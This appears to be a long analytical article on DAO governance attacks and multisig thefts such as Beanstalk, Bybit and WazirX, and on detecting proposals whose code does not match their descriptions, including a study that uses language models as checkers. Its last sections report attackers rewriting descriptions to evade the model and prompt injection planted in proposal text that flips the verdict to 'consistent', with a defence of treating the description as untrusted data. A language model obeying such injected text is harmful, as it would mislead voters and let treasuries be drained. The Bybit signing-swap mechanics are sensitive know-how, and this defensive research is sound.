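Beanstalk's creators did look at the proposals before the attack. They said at the town hall that these were the first on-chain proposals Beanstalk Farms had not known about beforehand, and that they had found them odd. They saw that one had published source code for a donation to Ukraine and assumed the other was a second copy of it. "Frankly, we didn't think much of it," they said, according to the notes. The name InitBip18 probably encouraged the mistake. BIP-18 was blank, and the contract for BIP-19 had "Bip18" in its name, so a reader could reasonably suppose that the proposer had botched the first attempt and tried again.

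A checker that compared each proposal with its own code would have had trouble detecting the deceit, which came from presenting BIP-18 and BIP-19 together. BIP-19's description was accurate, as far as anyone has reported, and BIP-18 made no claim that its code could contradict. Cai and colleagues' rule for separating malicious mismatches from irresponsible ones might have classed BIP-18 as irresponsible.

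It is also unclear how much the deceit mattered. The creators said they had believed the voting system was secure against any hostile proposal. If so, even an openly labelled theft would have looked harmless to them, because its author held about 0.1% of the Stalk and nobody else was going to vote for it. They might have ignored BIP-18 even if it had not mentioned Ukraine.

The lost day mattered because the creators held owner's powers over the contract. After the theft, they immediately paused Beanstalk and removed its governance function. If they had understood the danger a few hours earlier, they could have done the same in time to save the deposits.

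An attacker who wants to win a vote by deceit has to mislead most of the people who vote. If he is trying to delay an alarm instead, he has to mislead everyone who might recognise the danger and be believed, but only until the payload runs. At Beanstalk, that meant misleading a small team for a little over 24 hours. This also helps defenders, because an accurate report of the proposal's effects has to convince only one person who can stop it, rather than a majority of voters.

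### BonkDAO: a transfer in plain words

In July 2026 BonkDAO, which holds funds for BONK, a dog-themed cryptocurrency on the Solana blockchain, lost more than $21 million to a proposal that was hardly disguised. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reports that the proposal, submitted on 30 June, was presented as introducing a "Sowellian" model of governance. Below that description, it listed two actions, one that added metadata and one that sent 4.4 trillion BONK to an address.

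Voters could see the payment and its size on the screen without decoding anything. There was therefore no mismatch if the description includes everything on the screen from which people decide, as the term has been used so far. The transfer was a mismatch only if the description is limited to the prose about governance.

The proposal had been up for a week when one address cast 882 billion votes, just enough to reach the quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid result. Six other addresses voted, and the proposal passed with 99.9% in favour. According to the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, cited by Protos, one wallet had bought or borrowed about $8 million worth of BONK over several days. The tokens used to vote came to only a fifth of the number the DAO paid out, and their holder could sell or return them afterwards.

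The large vote came on the last day, and the money moved once voting ended. Feichtinger and colleagues call this tactic vote sniping. It leaves opponents no time to respond. A waiting period also gives less warning when the deciding votes come at the end of it. For most of that week, a member who read the proposal would have seen that it demanded the whole treasury, but also that it was heading for failure because hardly anyone had voted. Beanstalk's one-day wait had the same weakness, since the votes arrived in the transaction that executed the proposal. A timelock after the vote, as in the OpenZeppelin template, gives a much clearer warning, because by then everyone can see that the proposal has passed.

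People still disagree about whether this was theft. Most of the BONK went to a multisig, a wallet that several people must sign for, which appears to belong to a new organisation called BONK 2.0 DAO. According to Protos, the security expert Taylor Monahan considers the definition of a governance attack loose and subjective, and sees whether this one amounted to wire fraud as a separate question. Ogle, an adviser to another cryptocurrency project, asked whether this was simply a DAO working as designed. Either way, a tool that worked out the proposal's effects would have reported a transfer of 4.4 trillion BONK to a stranger's address, which members could already see.

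### Finding out whether anyone is watching

The attacker who robbed Synthetify, another DAO on Solana, in October 2023 first checked whether anyone would object. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the DAO had been inactive since the previous December. He bought more of its tokens than its three biggest holders had, then submitted more than 20 spam proposals over two months. Each stayed open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. He then submitted a proposal whose code let him withdraw the funds.

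Feichtinger and colleagues classify this as hiding a harmful proposal in a flood of others. The flood was probably more useful as a test of whether anyone read the proposals. If nobody did, the attacker didn't need a distraction, but he had to know that before risking the proposal that mattered. Within minutes, an automatic check could have picked out the one proposal that moved money, but there was nobody to receive the result.

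Members of Indexed Finance, a DAO for managing investment portfolios, understood two takeover proposals but had only their votes to stop them. On 16 November 2023 an attacker bought tokens and proposed to give himself control of the DAO's timelock contract, which held its remaining assets. A founder raised the alarm, and members narrowly voted the proposal down. Six days later another account tried the same thing with more tokens, and members did not have enough votes to defeat it.

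Their one remaining defence was a proposal they had put forward a day earlier, which would have locked the assets away from everyone permanently. The new attacker had bought his tokens too late to vote on it. Neither side wanted the assets locked, so they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the escape to luck and unorthodox proposals, which seems fair. Correct descriptions had given the members time to bargain, but nobody had the authority to cancel the attack.

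### When a check becomes a warning

In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance said its monitoring had caught a suspicious proposal less than 48 hours before it could take effect. According to Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, the target was a DAO with a treasury of about $1.2 million and a low threshold for submitting proposals. Binance says it helped neutralise the threat. This is a company's account of its own success, and it is hard to judge without knowing which DAO was involved. But it resembles the Tornado Cash proposal two months earlier, when the first warning also came from outsiders who happened to be looking.

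Forty-eight hours is short if a specialist must spend part of it decoding the payload and the rest finding someone who can act. Software that computes the effects in minutes leaves nearly the whole period for persuading people and stopping the proposal. This helps where someone is watching and has the power to cancel or pause. It would not have helped at BonkDAO and Synthetify, where too few people were paying attention.

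Beanstalk had attentive people with the power to act, but even there the check would have needed a rule for missing code. A simulation run during the wait would have found no program at BIP-18's address and therefore no theft. A report of "no effects found" would have made matters worse. The tool would have needed to report that nobody could yet know the effects, and the team would have needed to treat that as a reason to block the proposal.

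Stephens, who runs the auditing company Veridise, argues that his company's testing tool could have flagged the attack during those 24 hours. The tool looks for a single depositor gaining a dominant stake within one transaction, so it could have exposed the flaw in the voting system without seeing the missing payload. He has a product to sell, but the claim is plausible. The flaw had existed since launch, though, and Hoang and Nguyen report that a user had already pointed it out on 13 February 2022, two months before the theft, and that an administrator ignored him.

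After they were attacked, Beanstalk and Indexed Finance both moved the power to execute proposals from token votes to multisig wallets, so no one could move the money with borrowed or purchased tokens alone. The last safeguard in each DAO was then a small group of people who had to read a transaction correctly before signing it.

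## Bybit, 2025: signers saw one transaction and approved another

On 21 February 2025, three keyholders for a wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit signed what they thought was a routine transfer. The instruction they actually signed replaced the wallet's code, and thieves then emptied the wallet of about $1.5 billion. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls this the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes it to North Korea.

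The wallet was a multisig, the arrangement that Beanstalk and Indexed Finance adopted after their own attacks. Its code let money leave only with three signatures, from a group of six according to Cyfrin Updraft's *Case Study Bybit Hack*. The signers approved an instruction that removed this rule, which amounted to an amendment even though nobody held a vote. The web page they saw served as the description, and the instruction their devices signed was the payload.

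### The page and the payload

Bybit kept ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and from time to time moved some of it to a wallet for everyday business. It ran the cold wallet with Safe, a widely used multisig system. One signer proposes a transaction on Safe's web page and signs it with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the key and has its own screen. The other signers see the transaction on the same page and add their signatures. Once the transaction has three signatures, anyone can submit it to Ethereum.

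The attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and from there altered a script on the web page. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) summarises the interim report by Sygnia, the security firm Bybit hired to investigate. Sygnia found the altered script on every machine that Bybit's staff had used to start or sign the transaction, but no sign of a break-in at Bybit. The script acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other, which probably belonged to the attackers. Two minutes after the malicious transaction ran, the attackers replaced the script with a clean version.

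Rivas and colleagues explain that when a signer pressed the button to sign, the script saved a copy of the original transaction, replaced several fields with the attackers' values and sent the altered version to the hardware wallet. When the signature came back, the script restored the original details and attached the signature to them. The next signer therefore saw an ordinary transfer waiting for approval. The script inserted the same values each time, so the attackers ended up with three valid signatures on one hidden instruction.

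The table compares that instruction with an ordinary transfer that Rivas and colleagues give as an example.

| Field | Ordinary transfer | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's everyday wallet | A contract the attackers had written |
| Ether to send | 60,000 | 0 |
| Data | Empty | transfer(address of the attackers' replacement code, 0) |
| Operation | 0 (ordinary call) | 1 (delegatecall) |

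Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last of the three to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that the page was at Safe's real web address and showed the correct destination and data, and that he did not check the data on his hardware wallet before signing. Rivas and colleagues infer from the script that the other signers also saw the intended transfer on the page. Bybit (2025) announced on the day of the theft that the attack had "masked the signing interface".

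### How a transfer of nothing replaced the wallet's code

A Safe wallet is a proxy. Its storage slot 0 holds the address of the code it runs, and slot 4 holds the number of signatures it requires. Signers can approve either an ordinary call to another contract or a delegatecall.

Three days before the theft, the attackers put two contracts on Ethereum. One had a function called transfer, which took an address and an amount, like the standard function for sending tokens. It wrote the address into storage slot 0, ignored the amount and sent no tokens. Because Bybit's wallet ran the function through a delegatecall, it changed slot 0 of the wallet instead of the attackers' own contract, as an ordinary call would have done. That slot held the address of the wallet's code, so the contract listed as the recipient became the wallet's new code.

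CertiK thinks the attackers chose this method to avoid suspicion. A signer who decoded the data would have seen a call to "transfer" rather than to a function with a name like "upgrade".

The attackers submitted the instruction themselves. The wallet's existing code checked that the three signatures matched the instruction, then ran it. From then on, the wallet passed every call to the attackers' second contract, which had functions for sweeping out ether and tokens without any signatures. Slot 4 still held the number three, but the new code never read it. According to BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026), five more transactions took 401,346 ether and most of the rest of the haul in tokens that represent ether.

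Safe's developers described the payload as a "disguised malicious transaction" in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025). They reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts. That is consistent with how the attack worked, since the contracts carried out an instruction that three authorised people had signed.

### Three signers, one display

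The attackers could not alter what the hardware wallets showed. BlockSec points out that the details on those screens would have differed from the page, so each signer had a second source of information, though its usefulness depended on the device. Some hardware wallets support EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for signing structured messages, and can list the message's fields. On others, signers approve data they cannot read, which is called blind signing.

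Even a device that lists the fields shows the data as a string of hexadecimal digits. The clearest technical warning was the operation field, which had changed from 0 (call) to 1 (delegatecall). Rivas and colleagues note that Bybit had legitimately used a delegatecall to move tokens on 14 January, so a signer might have accepted this one too. The amount should have been easier to catch, because the signers expected to move a large sum of ether and the instruction sent none.

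People require several signatures because they expect one signer to notice what another misses. Suppose each of three signers has a 10% chance of missing a false transaction. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If every error comes from one misleading display that fools all of them, the chance is 1 in 10. Requiring two more signatures would reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000 if the errors are independent, but wouldn't change it if the same display fools everyone.

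Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *c* be the probability that the shared display fools everyone, and let *r* be the probability that a signer misses the problem for some reason of his own when it doesn't. The probability that all three miss it is

P = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*³.

With *c* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.09, each signer still misses about 10% of false transactions, and the display causes only a tenth of those misses. Yet all three now fail together about once in 93 attempts, more than ten times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The percentages are illustrative, but adding signers does not change the *c* term.

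At Bybit, everything on the web page looked right, so anyone who relied on it alone was almost certain to be deceived, however carefully they read it. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that multisigs no longer guarantee security if attackers can compromise the signers. A multisig still protects against one stolen key or one dishonest employee, since those affect a single signature. It protects much less against a weakness all the signers share, such as a compromised web page they all use or a habit of not reading the hardware wallet.

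A computer could also have detected the problem after the first signature. Each signature covered the hidden instruction, but the script sent the signature to Safe's server with the details of the honest transfer, which it did not match. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the server accepted the mismatch. They also confirmed that a check Safe has since added rejects such submissions. However, attackers who control the page could still get past this check by sending the server the hidden instruction with its matching signature while showing signers the honest transfer.

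### WazirX: rejected signatures that still worked

Seven months earlier, the Indian exchange WazirX had lost about $235 million even though its custody provider, Liminal, did compare signatures with transactions. WazirX used a Safe wallet that required four approvals from six keys. Its staff held five of the keys, and Liminal held the sixth.

According to Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident*, a WazirX employee tried to send GALA tokens on 18 July 2024. Liminal's server supplied the correct hash for the transfer, received a signature on a different hash, and rejected it with an error message. A second employee tried, with the same result. Staff then tried to send USDT, a dollar-backed token. Two of them signed the real transfer, but the third unknowingly signed something else. Liminal approved the transaction with its key, and Ethereum rejected it because one signature was invalid.

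Each failed transfer gave the attackers one more signature on the same hidden instruction. A signature remains valid for what it covers even after being rejected, and the attackers had kept copies. *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* explains why they also needed the honest transfers to fail. Every Safe transaction includes a nonce, a counter that rises after each success, so one successful transfer would have made the collected signatures useless. None succeeded, and the attackers submitted the hidden instruction with its three signatures. Liminal's key supplied the fourth approval, and a delegatecall replaced the wallet's code, as one later did at Bybit.

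The fourth approval came from a different company, Liminal, and should have been an independent check. Liminal says that its key approves a transaction once the client has supplied enough valid signatures, and that the attackers had put legitimate details in the fields its policy checks examined. The key therefore added little protection once the other three signers had been deceived. *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* suggests that Liminal compared hashes only when someone created a transaction, not when later signers approved it. This would explain why the server stopped both GALA transfers but let the USDT transfer through.

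The same analysis recommends a 24-hour halt after any failed signature. That seems a good rule for any committee that approves amendments. The comparison detected the deception twice, but the error message looked like a technical fault and people tried again.

CoinDesk's *WazirX, Liminal Custody Blame Each Other* (2024) reported the dispute between the two companies the next day. WazirX said, according to PYMNTS, that Liminal's interface had displayed one thing while WazirX's staff signed another, and it suspected that someone had replaced the payload. Liminal answered that nobody had breached its systems and blamed three compromised devices at WazirX. WazirX then hired the security firm Mandiant. Inc42's *Forensic Probe Reveals WazirX’s Systems & Laptops Not Compromised* relays WazirX's account that Mandiant found the exchange's laptops clean.

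Liminal's best evidence is that its server sent out the right hash and got back a signature on a different one. This suggests that the switch happened after the data left the server, but not that the laptops were infected. At Bybit, a script from the wallet provider made the switch in the signers' browsers. Liminal's *WazirX Incident Update* instead compares the case to Radiant Capital, a lending project that lost about $50 million in October 2024 after attackers put malware on its developers' machines. The public evidence doesn't show which route the attackers used at WazirX, but the companies agree that the signers approved something other than what they saw.

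### Recomputing the hash

A signer can avoid relying on the page by calculating the transaction's hash on a separate device. For a Safe wallet, the hash has roughly this form:

*h* = H(wallet, destination, amount, data, operation, gas settings, nonce).

The signer uses a second computer to calculate the hash *h* from the intended values, then compares it with the hash on the hardware wallet. CertiK recommends this kind of check. It would have exposed the switch at Bybit, because changing the destination, amount, data or operation changes *h*.

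The meaning of a match depends on where the signer gets the values. If he types them from his own record of the planned transfer, a match means the hardware wallet is about to sign that transfer. If the second computer downloads them from the wallet provider, a match means only that the device and the provider have the same transaction, which could be the attackers'. The script at Bybit happened to leave the original transaction on the server, so even downloaded values would have revealed the mismatch. More careful attackers could have stored the hidden instruction there instead.

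Signers also have to compare the whole hash, which has 64 hexadecimal digits. If they check only the first four and last four, attackers can search for a transaction whose hash matches on those digits, as they do for lookalike addresses. At a billion attempts a second, the search would take around four seconds. At Bybit, the attackers could have varied the amount in the false transfer to find a match, because their code ignored it. Even a signer who compares every digit still has to trust the hardware wallet and the program on the second computer.

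### Making the device's screen readable

A hash match doesn't show what a transaction does, so wallet developers have also tried to make the device's screen easier to understand. EIP-712 lets the device label the outer fields, but Rivas and colleagues explain that the standard cannot decode an instruction nested inside the data field, and they call for new standards that can.

ERC-7730, which the hardware wallet maker Ledger first proposed, is meant to show signers what they are approving. A contract's developers write a file that tells wallets how to present each of its functions, for example by showing "Send" with a recipient and an amount instead of a row of digits. The signer then trusts whoever wrote the file, whoever accepted it, and the wallet software that applies it.

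This works best for well-known contracts. No honest developer would have written a file describing the attackers' contract at Bybit, so at best, a device could have shown a delegatecall to an unknown contract. A device that relied only on the function's name would have labelled the call a transfer. Like a proposal's text, the file can also fail to match the code.

In February 2026, a year after the theft, BlockSec still described readable summaries on hardware wallets as an open problem. Safe had promised to lead an industry-wide effort to make transactions easier to verify, and ChainCatcher's *The North Korean hacker group TraderTraitor is behind the Bybit theft incident* reports that Safe published a guide for signers. The guide helps only signers who follow it every time, even for routine transfers.

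### Restricting what signatures can do

Other defences limit the damage when signers make a mistake. Safe supports guards, which are contracts that inspect each transaction and can block it. *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* examined the 1,719 successful transactions from WazirX's wallet and found that only the attack had used a delegatecall. A guard forbidding delegatecalls would have stopped the theft without blocking any of the other transactions. Bybit would have needed exceptions for transfers like the one it made in January.

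Signers can remove a guard, so attackers could try to trick them into doing that first. The attackers would then have to deceive the signers twice, and the guard's removal would be visible in between. BlockSec suggests a timelock or a second confirmation for any change to a wallet's code, though a delay helps only if someone is watching. Rivas and colleagues go further and argue that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet, built only to send ether and tokens, with no delegatecall to arbitrary contracts.

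### Comparing the changes with a list

Organisations that upgrade contracts regularly can't forbid changes to code. Optimism, a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, publishes upgrade tasks in which signers simulate the transaction and compare the resulting storage changes with a written list of expected changes. The signers also check that the hash on their hardware wallets matches the transaction they simulated.

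Applied to Bybit's transfer, such a list might have looked like this.

| Item | Expected change | Change from the signed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cold wallet's ether | Falls by the amount of the transfer | None |
| Everyday wallet's ether | Rises by the same amount | None |
| Cold wallet's nonce | Rises by one | Rises by one |
| Cold wallet's slot 0 | None | Changes to the address of the attackers' code |

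A signer wouldn't need to understand delegatecall to see that something was badly wrong. The list of changes must include a frame condition, which says that everything not listed stays the same. Otherwise a more careful attacker could make the expected transfer and also change slot 0 in the same transaction, and every listed item would match.

The simulation also has to use the instruction that the device will sign. Radiant's signers ran simulations, and CertiK reports that these did not reveal the attack, presumably because the simulator received the legitimate transaction while the hardware wallets received the malicious one. This is why Optimism's procedure needs both the list and the hash. Even then, signers trust the simulator and assume that the blockchain's state won't change significantly before the transaction runs.

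They also depend on whoever wrote the list. If the developer who prepared a malicious upgrade also wrote the expected changes, the two will match. Several signers checking against that list would still be relying on one source, much as Bybit's signers relied on one page. Somebody else should therefore work out the expected changes from the upgrade's stated purpose. In a genuine upgrade, the entry that holds the address of a proxy's code should change. Signers can confirm that the new address is the one on the list, but they still have to find out what the code there does.

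## Checking Ethereum proposals against their descriptions

Signers can compare an upgrade with a list of expected changes only if somebody has written the list, and members of a DAO rarely have one. Somebody has to work out from the proposal's description what the payload should do. Two groups of researchers have written software to do this and run it on thousands of past proposals. Both found many descriptions that leave out what the code does, but their figures differ widely.

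### Two surveys

In March 2024 Ma and colleagues reported that, of 25,051 proposals from DAOs on nine blockchains, 16,497 did not describe their code and only 2,536 described it fully. The peer-reviewed version, *Understanding Security Issues in the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, April 2025), covers 35,518 proposals and excludes DAOs with hardly any activity.

Their program picks out the sentences in a description that seem to be about code and extracts an action, its object and any details from each. It then decodes the payload into function calls. It counts a function as described if its name is close enough in meaning to one of the extracted actions. It counts an address or a number as described only if it appears in the description, though it also accepts an address's public name.

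| Result | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Description does not cover the code | 16,497 | 22,042 |
| Description of an action, but no code | 2,651 | 2,384 |
| Some function or value missing from the description | 3,830 | 8,268 |
| Description denies something the code does | 0 | 0 |
| Description covers every function and value | 2,536 | 3,018 |
| Sum of these categories | 25,514 | 35,712 |
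| Proposals examined | 25,051 | 35,518 |

The category counts should add up to the number of proposals, but their total is 463 too high in the first version and 194 too high in the second. All of the excess in the second version comes from DAOs that wrote their own governance contracts, where the categories add up to 1,444 for 1,250 proposals. In both versions, about nine in ten proposals fail the test, and the errors are too small to change that result.

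Proposers may have lied even where the table shows zeros, because the program looks for a contradiction only where a description denies an action, as in "this does not change the owner". If a proposer gives a false amount or the wrong recipient, the program records a missing value, just as it would for an honest proposer who left that detail out.

The attack on YAM is an example. Its recycled description did not mention handing over the governance contract, and Ma and colleagues classify it as merely incomplete. (Their text puts the loss at $3.1 million, but their table lists the attack as blocked, with $2.1 million at stake. The first version has the loss following "once it succeeded", which suggests that they meant the loss that would have followed.)

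Ma and colleagues also tested their method on 13 known attacks, and it flagged all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method flags about 91% of all proposals. Flagging 91% of proposals at random would catch all 13 attacks about one time in three.

### Five percent or ninety

Cai and colleagues found a much lower rate in September 2026. Their program scanned 10,190 executed proposals from 358 DAOs on Ethereum and flagged 671. They read these and confirmed 544 as mismatches, about 5% of all those scanned, and left the other 127 as ambiguous. The 544 consist of the 69 malicious and 475 irresponsible proposals.

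Most of the difference comes from what each group requires of a description. "Give grant to team" fails Ma and colleagues' test because it states neither the wallet nor the amount. Cai and colleagues' basic criterion is whether a reader could infer each action from the text, and most readers could infer a payment to the team.

The two studies also examined different proposals. Ma and colleagues included many from Aragon, a service that helps people set up DAOs. In the later version, 18,581 of the 22,042 proposals that did not describe their code came from Aragon. Cai and colleagues included only DAOs on Ethereum that had published their source code and carried out at least one proposal.

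Both groups also studied proposals from the voting site Tally, which allows a closer comparison. Of the 8,999 Tally proposals in Ma and colleagues' later version, 85% fail. Cai and colleagues had experts label 3,864 executed Tally proposals by hand, and the experts judged 893 (23%) to be mismatched. Ma and colleagues found no description of the code in 27% of theirs. That is close to 23%, so the two groups may largely agree about the worst descriptions and disagree about those that leave out a function or a value. But the samples cover different blockchains, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

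Cai and colleagues' own figures are harder to reconcile. In their appendix, they write that annotators sorted the 893 mismatched proposals into 69 malicious and 475 irresponsible ones. These total 544, leaving 349 unaccounted for. In the main text, they give the same two counts as results from the scan of 10,190 proposals, which they describe as separate from the labelled set.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. At its reported accuracy, the program should raise about 1,070 flags on the 3,864 labelled proposals. It raised only 671 on the scan, which was nearly three times as large and drew on more than twice as many DAOs. Perhaps the two sets overlap very little, or the scan used a stricter rule. The final version of the paper, due at a security conference in November 2026, may clear this up.

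A smaller problem is that Cai and colleagues cite Feichtinger and colleagues for 33 documented attacks, but Feichtinger and colleagues' paper covers 28 incidents. Feichtinger and colleagues also keep a dataset online, which may have grown since. Cai and colleagues put the losses from the 26 attacks that involved a mismatch at $201 million. Most of that must come from the figure usually given for Beanstalk.

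Probably between 5% and 23% of executed Ethereum proposals contain an undisclosed action, depending on how strictly one reads the descriptions. Less than 1% of executed proposals have been called malicious by anyone, so a useful detector has to distinguish these from a much larger number of careless ones.

### Running a proposal before the vote

Cai and colleagues' detector first runs the payload on a fork, a private copy of the blockchain's state at a chosen moment, to determine what it does without affecting the real network. This way, voters don't have to rely on a simulation supplied by the proposer.

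A governance contract won't execute a payload until the proposal has been through the whole procedure, and DAOs have different procedures. The detector therefore reconstructs each DAO's procedure from past transactions with its governance contract. It collects the waiting periods, the addresses that have voted, and the functions that members used to propose, vote and execute.

For a new proposal, the detector forks Ethereum at the block after submission, moves the copy's clock forward to the start of voting and has past voters vote in favour. It does not need their keys, because Foundry, the testing toolkit it uses, can act as any address on the copy. The detector chooses past voters because an address chosen at random would have no voting power. It then moves the clock past the end of the vote, queues the proposal, moves the clock past any timelock and executes the payload. This shows what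 the payload would do if the proposal passed, before anyone has voted on the real network.

The raw trace is long, so a filter removes calls that only read data, steps that belong to the test script, and steps inside a delegatecall. Cai and colleagues say the delegatecall steps mostly repeat calls recorded elsewhere in the trace. The filter leaves a list of actions, each with a function's name and its inputs.

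This worked for 9,098 of the 10,190 proposals, or 89.3%. The others failed because a transaction reverted, a price feed was unavailable on the fork, or the DAO had an unusual way of voting. Cai and colleagues write that none of these failures was silent, so a reviewer can treat "could not simulate" as a warning. An attacker might try to make a simulation fail, so a voting site should not let a proposal through just because the detector reports nothing.

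### A quotation for every action

The detector then gives the description and the list of actions to a large language model. For each action, the model has to quote a phrase from the description that justifies it, or answer that there is none. The model is not asked whether the description and the actions agree. An action without a supporting phrase counts as undisclosed.

A program can check part of the answer by searching the description for the quoted words. It is harder to tell whether those words support the action, because a vague sentence about "management" or "operations" could seem to cover almost anything, including a transfer of ownership.

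Cai and colleagues therefore add stricter rules for high-risk actions, such as transfers and changes of owner. The phrase supporting such an action must contain an address, an amount or a named operation. A general verb such as "update" is not enough. A second set of instructions tells the model to reject a quotation that does not appear in the description, that would justify many different actions, or that has little to do with the proposal's stated purpose. The detector repeats the judgement five times and takes the most common answer.

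The Pepe Cash proposal is a simple example. Its payload was a single call to the PCASH token contract, and the one important line in its trace was a transfer of 1.26207 × 10³¹ units. Each unit is 10⁻¹⁸ of a token, so the transfer was for 12.62 trillion tokens.

| Detail | Description | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Transfer of PCASH | Transfer of PCASH |
| Recipient | The marketing wallet, 0x9c44… | 0xfd63… |
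| Amount | 4.026 trillion | 12.62 trillion |

The model searches for a phrase that justifies the transfer and finds the sentence about the marketing wallet. Because a transfer is high-risk, the phrase also has to support the recipient and the amount. It supports neither, so the detector flags the proposal. Cai and colleagues report that after the real vote, the proceeds went through Tornado Cash.

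A careful voter could have found another problem in the description alone. The proposer wrote that 4.026 trillion tokens were 66% of the wallet's holdings, which makes the total 6.1 trillion, not enough to pay out 12.62 trillion. Either the tokens came from somewhere else or the figures were wrong.

A program could have caught this case without a language model by searching the description for the recipient's address, which was missing. Ma and colleagues' program does this. The sentence would have passed the short form of Cai and colleagues' rule, which requires only some address, amount or named operation, but the longer instructions make the model check whether the details fit. Ordinary software would be safer for comparing addresses and amounts because it compares every digit, while a language model might overlook a lookalike address, as people do. The model is more useful for judging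 whether a phrase such as "fund the marketing campaign" covers a particular payment.

### Accuracy

Cai and colleagues tested the detector on the 3,864 proposals that experts had labelled. It flagged 878 of the 893 mismatched proposals, a recall of 98.3%. It also raised about 200 false alarms, so its precision, the share of flagged proposals that were mismatched, was 81.7%. Without the stricter rules for high-risk actions, recall fell to 82.4%, and precision hardly changed.

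The researchers chose to accept false alarms because a reviewer can dismiss one in a few minutes, while a stolen treasury may be impossible to recover. They want platforms and security firms to use the detector to pick out proposals for closer review, and do not suggest letting it approve or reject any. In the scan, a reviewer would have had to read 671 flagged proposals to find the 69 that they call malicious, or about ten for each malicious one. Five passes with GPT-4o, the model in the deployed version, cost about eight cents per proposal, far less than the reviewer's time.

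The 98.3% figure may be too high. The experts used almost the same test as the detector, checking for each action whether some phrase in the description accounted for it. They also worked from the filtered trace, so if the filter had removed a harmful action, they would not have seen it, and the proposal could have counted as correctly matched.

The figure also doesn't measure how many attacks the detector catches. Most mismatches in the set were presumably careless, and an administrator who describes a change of owner as an "update" is easy to catch.

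An earlier test on 144 labelled proposals raises another doubt. The reported percentages for GPT-4o fit a sample of 88 mismatched proposals and 56 honest ones. With the stricter rules, it found all 88 at a precision of 79.3%, so 23 of its 111 flags were false alarms. It therefore flagged 41% of the honest proposals in the small sample, compared with about 7% in the large one. Precision was similar in both only because mismatches made up 61% of the small sample and 23% of the large one. The 144 proposals may have been unusually difficult. But if the detector flagged 41% of the honest proposals in the large sample, only about 42% of its flags there would be correct.

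### One question or many

Cai and colleagues also used the 144 proposals to compare two ways of questioning eight models. One asked for a quotation for each action, and the other asked only whether the code did anything harmful or hidden that the description left out. Neither included the stricter rules.

| Model | Recall, one question | Recall, per action | Precision, one question | Precision, per action |
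|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 83.0% | 61.2% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 85.7% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 98.9% | 71.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 64.8% | 92.0% | 70.4% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.8% | 98.5% | 72.3% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.4% | 93.7% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.1% | 85.7% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.0% | 92.0% | 75.9% | 62.0% |

Recall rose for every model when it checked the proposal's actions one at a time. A model asked one question about the whole proposal can accept a vague summary as covering everything, while checking each action makes it harder to overlook the single line that changes an owner. Using a more capable model did not reliably make up for asking only one question, and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest recall of all the models in that setup.

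The precision figures are less encouraging. Since 61% of the sample was mismatched, flagging every proposal would give 61% precision and perfect recall. GPT-4o with one question was no more precise than picking proposals at random. GPT-5 had the highest recall when it worked action by action, but its figures imply that it flagged 143 of the 144 proposals, which is of no use to a reviewer. The results for GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o are better evidence for the method because they improved in both precision and recall.

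Anyone using language models to review amendments could use the same procedure. It gives the reviewer a list of actions with a quotation beside each, so she can check the doubtful ones herself, which she couldn't do with only an overall verdict of "consistent".

### Attackers who know the detector

The proposers in the historical data did not know about this detector. To see what an informed attacker could do, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 84 deceptive descriptions to get past the detector without changing the payloads. Some attackers had the detector's exact instructions, and others knew only the published method.

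The defence stopped about 70% of attempts by attackers who had the exact instructions and about 80% of attempts by the others. An attempt counted as stopped if the detector flagged it or if a separate model standing in for a voter noticed the dangerous recipient or amount, so the detector alone may have stopped fewer. The deceptive descriptions that Cai and colleagues discuss generally use broad wording, sound like routine business, or disclose one action and omit another.

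Stopping 70 to 80% of attempts gives little protection if the attacker can practise. Cai and colleagues have published the detector's code and instructions, so he can run his own copy and submit only a description that passes. If one attempt in five succeeds and attempts are independent, he needs five on average and has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten. Real attempts are not independent, since some payloads are harder to disguise than others, but each attempt costs him only a few cents. The full 98.3% recall, which Cai and colleagues suggest a realistic proposer would face, applies only to a proposer who doesn't practise.

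They also tried to strengthen the detector by having a model write new rules after each round of attacks. The new rules helped slightly against the attacks that had prompted them. But on proposals not used to write the rules, the original detector stopped 77.8% of attacks, while the one with the new rules stopped 66.7%. This suggests that adding rules for each new wording doesn't work.

A DAO could avoid much of this problem by showing voters a proposal's dangerous actions regardless of what its description contains. A change of owner still appears in the trace even when clever wording causes a language model to misjudge whether the description covers it. Cai and colleagues recommend requiring a reproducible summary of a proposal's effects before the vote.

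The attacker writes the description, so he can also use it to give the model instructions, which is called prompt injection. Cai and colleagues added four kinds of false instruction to malicious descriptions. Without any defence, the most effective kind changed the verdict to "consistent" in 60% of cases, and at least one of the four worked in 68%. When they marked off the description as untrusted text and told the model to treat it only as material to examine, the success rate fell to 4%.

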